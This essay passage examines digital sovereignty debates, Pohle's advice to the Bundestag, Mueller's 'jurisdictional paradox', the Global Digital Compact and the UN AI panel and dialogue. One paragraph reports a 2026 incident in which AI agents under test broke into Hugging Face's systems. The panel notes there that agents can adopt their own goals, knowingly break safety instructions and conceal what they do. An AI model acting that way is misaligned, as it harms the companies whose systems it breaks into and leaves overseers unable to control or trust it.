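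The wider range makes the simplest form of the 2024 argument harder to defend. A discourse coalition needs a common account of the problem. A Chinese regulator who wants to control online speech and an Indigenous community that wants to control data about its members both talk about sovereignty, but they may have nothing else in common. They can weaken the multistakeholder model in different ways without agreeing on a replacement.

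### Advice to the Bundestag

In October 2023 the German parliament's digital committee held a hearing on international digital policy, for which the government was preparing a strategy. In her written evidence, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme für den Ausschuss für Digitales des Deutschen Bundestages* (2023), Pohle said that nobody had resolved how a strong emphasis on state sovereignty could fit in the long run with an open internet and with the multistakeholder principle at ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force.

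Pohle suggested that German policy should distinguish between the internet's layers, which are the global infrastructure, the data that flows over it and the commercial services that companies offer on top, rather than look for one principle to cover them all. In her view, the infrastructure "can and should" follow different governance principles from the other two. Germany could then support ICANN's way of working and still regulate an online marketplace by law. Pohle thought this would also answer some American worries about European sovereignty.

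Pohle's proposal is a sensible compromise, but it's not clear that the layers are separate enough. Nine years earlier, Musiani and Pohle had criticised the Tunis Agenda for dividing technical matters from public policy when the two were closely connected. Her own proposal has a similar problem. For instance, ICANN's rules on domain names involve registrants' names and addresses, so a law about personal data also affects the infrastructure.

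On China, she advised the committee not to treat European sovereignty only as a way to distinguish Europe from authoritarian states. She considers China's policy clearly more authoritarian, especially in its control of information. But the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act also combine market regulation with normative and geopolitical aims, and she thought Europeans were finding it harder to explain why China's rules were less proportionate than their own. She wanted Germany to use multilateral forums such as the UN and the G20 to talk with China where they had common ground, without giving up its values or endangering its cooperation with the United States.

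Pohle also thought the Global South had reason to fear that European infrastructure projects would serve European business first. She recommended that Germany develop local solutions with its partner countries and enable their civil society, companies and technical experts to take part in international policy forums and standards bodies. This could reduce Western overrepresentation at the IGF. She also asked the German government to involve non-state groups at home systematically instead of consulting them occasionally.

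Pohle wanted both more self-determination for Europe and more participation in global policy. Pohle and Steer (2025), in *Souveränität in Partnerschaften*, describe the EU's attempt to combine global cooperation with technological self-determination as a difficult balancing act.

### Can a state be sovereign on a global network?

Milton Mueller, an American scholar who co-founded the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, thinks the balancing act is bound to fail. In *Hague Keynote Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, Mueller (2020) defines sovereignty as supreme and exclusive authority. Each computer is on some state's territory, but he argues that connected computers are part of a shared virtual space that no state fully controls, a commons comparable to the high seas.

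Mueller calls the resulting dilemma the "jurisdictional paradox". A state can cut its digital connections and be supreme within its own isolated network, or it can try to become the one sovereign over the whole network. The first would ruin a modern economy, and only one state could ever achieve the second. In 2020 Mueller found that the internet had not broken up technically, since everyone still used the same basic protocol, but he warned that the conflict between the United States and China could lead to real fragmentation in the longer term. He saw "alignment", the attempt to make authority over networks match national borders, as already under way, and he considers it both inevitable and impossible to complete.

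In the Internet Governance Project's *The Debate on Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024), he puts more weight on the harm sovereignty would do. He allows that states could technically impose it, but says the result would be an economic and technical disaster. He was replying to the scholar Johannes Thumfart, whom he accused of calling sovereignty "constructed" without investigating how and why states construct it. This criticism applies less to Pohle, because her three dependencies are an attempt to explain why governments began to claim sovereignty when they did.

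Pohle's work also contains a reply to Mueller's dilemma. For the Bundestag, she described digital self-determination as a middle way between control by others and autarky. This does not require exclusive authority, so neither of Mueller's alternatives follows. She also points out that states have enforced national law online more effectively than the early theorists expected, from Chinese censorship to the GDPR. She doubts that the internet is still much of a commons when a handful of companies control the main points of access. *Infrastructural power* (2025) supports the idea of partial control with a typology of state strategies, including breaking up key nodes in the network and building smaller local ones.

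Pohle sees the GDPR as evidence that states can assert their authority. Mueller replies that it has mostly spread European rules across the world, because multinational companies found it easier to comply than to cut off European customers. He considers this the globalisation of one jurisdiction's law, not territorial sovereignty.

Much of this disagreement is about what "sovereignty" means. If sovereignty has to be exclusive, Mueller is right that nobody can have it on a connected network. But a government can challenge multistakeholder governance without exclusive control, because companies with customers in its territory have to obey its laws, and Mueller accepts that states have some power of this kind. His warning about what happens when many states do this at once is harder to answer. In 2020 he described the United States and China excluding each other's technology firms, and the Internet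 Governance Project's *IGP Year in Review 2025* (2025) found techno-nationalism increasingly becoming a global norm. Pohle recommends dialogue but has no rule for deciding whose law should give way.

### Does new language change who decides?

A sceptic could accept everything Pohle writes about discourse and still doubt that it matters, because ministers can praise sovereignty while the same people keep running the same institutions. Some of her examples support this doubt. Schengen routing failed, and by 2020 Brazil and India had only partly carried out their plans to keep data within their borders.

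Pohle first argues that language has changed institutions before. The "free and open Internet" was also only an idea, but it still affects how the infrastructure is run. In her study of the working group on enhanced cooperation, Pohle similarly treats the making of meanings and coalitions as part of governing rather than a prelude to it. This is a reason to study language, but it doesn't establish that any particular change in language has shifted power.

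Pohle's better answer is to point to legislation. The GDPR, the Digital Services Act and China's Cybersecurity Law are binding, and public authorities enforce them. These laws show that the exercise of state power has grown alongside claims to digital sovereignty, though not that the word "sovereignty" caused the laws.

Mueller provides the clearest case of a multistakeholder body giving way, though he uses it for a different purpose. ICANN had to completely reform its handling of registration data to comply with the GDPR. Its participants still worked out the new policy, but within limits set by European legislators. This is close to Pohle and Thiel's 2020 conclusion that multistakeholder governance is a parallel model suited to non-binding coordination, not an alternative to decisions by sovereign states. CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* similarly concludes that the multistakeholder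 model remains formally intact while states increasingly exercise power through security policy, criminal law and alliances.

In most areas, however, the new laws did not take decisions away from a multistakeholder forum. The IGF never set rules for online platforms. Companies largely set their own, and the laws have taken away some of that freedom. But the forums can no longer expect important questions to come to them. The UN's multilateral bodies face the same problem, since a government that can legislate at home, or through the EU, has less need of a UN resolution.

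Pohle has since begun to study the governance mechanisms of digital sovereignty as well as the discourses about it. She leads ClaimSov, a project with partners in Paris and Montreal, whose team is analysing both, according to re:publica's *Marielle-Sophie Düh*, a profile of one of the project's researchers.

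## What did the Global Digital Compact and the 2025 summit review change, including for AI?

In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology and AI. A year earlier, while diplomats were still preparing the talks, Pohle had listed it in her written evidence to the Bundestag as one of the many places where Germany has to negotiate digital policy, along with UNESCO, the ITU, the G7, the G20, the IGF and the follow-up to the world summit. At least five German ministries shared this work. Pohle wanted the government to make clear who represented Germany in each process and how they agreed on a common position. She also asked it to support the links between the Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.

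In these remarks, Pohle discusses managing German policy and does not assess the Compact itself. She does not appear to have commented publicly since then on the Compact, the 2025 summit review or the UN's AI bodies, so any application of her ideas to them is an inference.

### How governments negotiated the Compact

The idea for the Compact came from the UN's leadership. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* recounts that member states pledged to improve digital cooperation in 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, and that Secretary-General António Guterres took this up in a report the following year. In May 2023 he set out his proposals in a UN policy brief, *A Global Digital Compact*. He thought multistakeholder cooperation was urgent in three areas: closing the digital divide, keeping the online world open and safe, and governing AI. He also proposed a yearly Digital Cooperation Forum.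 Supporters of the IGF saw it as a rival, and governments left it out of the Compact.

Companies, civil society and technical bodies had their best chance to contribute in 2023, when they could send written submissions and speak at thematic sessions. They sent many submissions, and *Why (Not) Talk About Human Rights?* (2025), a study of how the language of rights in internet policy changes, analyses 174 documents that fed into the Compact. But the mixed drafting teams that Switzerland had suggested were never formed. Instead, two ambassadors, who by the end were those of Sweden and Zambia, wrote the drafts and revised them as governments commented. The first draft came out in April 2024, and three revisions followed by July. Governments adopted the final text on 22 September as an annex to the Pact for the Future.

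Many changes between the drafts of the UN's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) were small. In the first revision, governments recognised that digital divides were a challenge for "many countries". By the third, they had added "in particular developing countries", and they now wanted to close "all" the divides.

In the UN's third revision (2024), negotiators made another addition with larger consequences, confining the Compact's commitments to the "non-military domain". Governments then carried the phrase into their talks on the AI bodies that the Compact had promised. The opening lines of a UN draft (2025) of the terms for those bodies use the phrase to describe the Compact. In the version that governments adopted that August, the same lines apply it to the bodies themselves, whose activities "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". The Compact's wording thus led governments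 to exclude military AI from the bodies' work before the bodies existed. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in a separate group of experts in Geneva.

The Compact has five objectives:

1. Close digital divides and speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals.
2. Let more people take part in the digital economy and benefit from it.
3. Make the online world open, safe and respectful of human rights.
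4. Develop responsible and compatible ways of governing data.
5. Strengthen the international governance of AI.

The Global Digital Compact is part of a General Assembly resolution, so it commits states politically but not legally, and no court or agency can penalise a government that ignores it. Member states mostly confirmed what they had agreed on internet governance in Tunis. They recognised the IGF as the main multistakeholder platform for discussing the subject, promised to widen participation in it, and repeated the reference to enhanced cooperation, again without defining the term.

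### The AI panel and the AI dialogue

Governments' most concrete promises were about AI. They decided to create an international scientific panel and start a global dialogue on AI governance, but took another eleven months to agree on how either would work.

The UN's timetable for those talks, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, shows when outsiders could take part. Organisations could send written comments from 1 to 21 February 2025 and attend a consultation on 18 February. A week after the comments closed, the diplomats leading the talks issued their first outline papers, and a full draft followed on 19 March. Between then and 12 May, governments went through the draft five times and other groups got one information session.

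The General Assembly adopted the result, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN staff cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel's annual report reviews existing research and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can also issue shorter briefs when it sees a need. It cannot require companies to provide data or governments to act.

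The dialogue is open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders". It meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and includes a high-level segment for governments. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a non-binding summary.

Both bodies have to manage within the UN's existing resources and whatever governments, companies and foundations donate.

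The panel first met on 3 March 2026. Tony Oweke, who had earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described its difficulty in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*: governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. The Assembly tried to meet both needs by having governments appoint the members but not review or approve what they write.

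On 1 July the panel released a preliminary report covering seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel said that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. In his own statement, co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. In hers, co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, warned that humanity would miss the promised gains if it stayed on its present course.

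The panel's first brief, in September, was about an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. More worryingly, it said that current training methods can also lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a reason to expect that AI systems would stay controllable. It suggested that companies may no longer be able to treat AI safety as their own affair, because it could also concern the collective security of states. This conclusion is awkward for the panel, which has to leave out military AI,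 because armies and criminals can use the same methods to break into computers.

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives figures of over 4,200 people and more than 170 countries. By either count, the meeting was larger than the 2018 IGF.

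The co-chairs invited non-state participants, as well as governments, to apply to lead the thematic discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, co-led the discussion on safe and secure AI, the subject of Finlay's *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026).

In their summary, published in September, the co-chairs saw agreement emerging on four points that few governments would dispute. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them: AI holds promise if countries build their own capacity and weigh the risks, large gaps in computing power and skills persist, human rights and especially children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone. The co-chairs also noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance",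 which is most of what governments would have to settle before agreeing on rules.

Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab were more positive in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), calling the dialogue a rare opportunity when other avenues for cooperation were shrinking fast. That is a good reason to keep holding the dialogue, though after one meeting nobody can say whether it will change any government's policy.

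### UNESCO's earlier text on AI

In November 2021, three years before the Compact, UNESCO's General Conference adopted a more detailed text on AI, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Like UNESCO's 2003 text on cyberspace, it is a non-binding recommendation. Member states rejected the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance and agreed on guidance for areas such as data, education, health and the environment. UNESCO has since developed a questionnaire that governments can use to compare their laws and institutions with the recommendation.

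A group of 24 experts wrote the first draft in 2020, and government representatives revised it the following year. Governments may have softened the obligations here too, since the order of work resembles the 2003 case, but only a comparison of the drafts, like Pohle's for 2003, could confirm it. UNESCO is also involved in the newer arrangements, with some of its staff working alongside ITU colleagues in the AI panel's secretariat.

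### What the summit review decided

The twenty-year review of the world summit (WSIS+20) ended on 17 December 2025, when the General Assembly adopted an outcome document by consensus. The document schedules the next review for 2035, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*. DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain, considers the IGF's new permanent status the most significant result. Since 2006 the forum had operated under mandates of five or ten years, and dissatisfied governments could use each renewal to bargain.

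In 2019 Pohle complained that the Assembly gave the IGF neither long-term funding nor the authority to negotiate results. Permanent status only partly fixes these problems. It makes long-term planning easier and strengthens the case for a regular budget, but the IGF still takes no decisions and the big technology companies have no new reason to attend.

The review also had to deal with the overlap between the Compact and the summit's action lines, which cover many of the same topics. In the Compact, governments had said they expected the review to identify how the summit's processes could support the Compact. In December they asked UN agencies to bring together the follow-up to both. On AI, they relied on the panel and the dialogue they had set up four months earlier and stressed skills and research in developing countries.

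Consensus in the General Assembly means only that no government insisted on a vote. CircleID's *WSIS+20 a small light of hope in a darkening political landscape* describes restrained applause and many governments that were "equally unhappy" with the text. The United States rejected every reference to the Sustainable Development Goals, gender and climate, and entered reservations on many paragraphs. The G77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, found the whole package too weak and wanted clear financial commitments to close the digital divide and a stronger role for governments in internet governance. Russia disliked the role of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and Iran wanted a strong paragraph on enhanced cooperation.

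The American objection bears on Pohle's 2023 advice that Germany support the links between the Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals. Those goals were then fairly ordinary UN language. Two years later the United States, the largest technology power, would not accept any mention of them in a text on the same subjects.

The outcome has been slow to take effect so far. DENIC reports that the IGF's advisory group met in February and March 2026 to discuss how a permanent forum should work and how to modernise the summit's machinery. According to DENIC's next overview, both questions still dominated the debate in the second quarter, along with the search for global arrangements on AI.

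### Has the Compact shifted power to governments?

While governments were negotiating the Compact, many people who run the internet's technical systems feared that it would move internet policy to the UN in New York, where diplomats negotiate among themselves. Most were relieved by the result. CircleID's *What the Global Digital Compact taught us about future internet governance debates* says the technical community "can live with it", but that operators should watch the follow-up and the reference to enhanced cooperation. CENTR, the association of European domain registries, counted the Compact among the many documents that reconfirm the multistakeholder model. Its *Global Digital Compact and IG* (2024) also found that the adopted text reflected CENTR's own submission to some extent.

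The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, judged the Compact more harshly. Its *UN avoids surrendering the internet to Russia and China for now* credits the Compact with a foundation in human rights law, but argues that Russia and China imposed a shift towards state control by getting the General Assembly's role in digital governance acknowledged. This seems overstated, because the General Assembly had already renewed the IGF's mandate and conducted the summit review in 2015. The G77's complaint of December 2025 also counts against the argument, because its governments would not protest the lack of a larger role in internet policy if they had just gained control of it.

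IT for Change, an Indian civil society organisation, objected from the other side in the last stages of the talks. *Global Digital Compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook*, published on its platform Bot Populi, criticises the reliance on private investment to build digital infrastructure and on a multistakeholder model without accountability. Later events support the criticism about funding. The AI panel and dialogue depend partly on donations, which companies may make, and the G77 did not get the financial commitments it sought in the summit review. The criticism also has a long history. *Past debates over satellite broadcasting hold lessons for dialogues on AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, cites Pohle and Thiel and compares today's claims to digital sovereignty with the campaign for a New World Information and Communication Order. A handful of American and Chinese companies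 now take the place of that era's news agencies, controlling cloud computing, the leading AI models and the data used to train them.

Daniel Voelsen, who defended the IGF's open format, and Lisa Voigt thought the Compact's main problem was vagueness. In *Der Global Digital Compact der Vereinten Nationen* (2024), written two months before the Compact was adopted, they observed that governments were leaving the disputed questions to later processes. They were right, but through some of those processes governments did settle the terms of the AI bodies in 2025 and the future of the IGF four months later. Governments have still not agreed on what enhanced cooperation means, twenty years after Tunis, or on what international AI governance should cover.

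The Compact put governments at the centre of the UN's work on AI, where there was no older multistakeholder arrangement like ICANN to prevent it. It did not give governments control of the internet, and the companies that build AI still control that technology.

### Consulted, or shaping the result?

In her advice to the Bundestag, Pohle contrasted one-off consultations with systematic involvement. Her study of the working group on enhanced cooperation shows why the difference matters, since the group's members were free to ignore the public survey. Applying this distinction to the Compact and its AI bodies is an inference from her work, and the result varies by stage.

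Outsiders were mostly in the weaker position during the drafting. They could comment before there was a text, but governments negotiated the wording. The technical community still had some effect at that stage, and the CircleID article credits much of this to friendly member states that argued its case. Publishers had done something similar at UNESCO by taking their objections to the US government. A group without a sympathetic government cannot count on such influence.

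The scientific panel is the clearest exception. Its members both write and approve their own findings, which the experts at UNESCO could not do with the 2003 Recommendation. But governments gave up control over a text that does not require them to do anything. This fits what Pohle found at UNESCO's ethics conferences, where speakers could be bold because no state had to act on what they said.

The dialogue falls somewhere in between. People from outside government helped lead its first discussions, but the co-chairs alone wrote the summary. The next round will be more formal. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as the new co-chairs, as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. They must hold intergovernmental consultations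 and reach "common understandings" on the priorities for AI governance, taking other stakeholders' contributions into account. The understandings will inform a review of the Compact in September 2027, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. Companies, researchers and civil society groups can speak at the dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, but only governments will negotiate the understandings.
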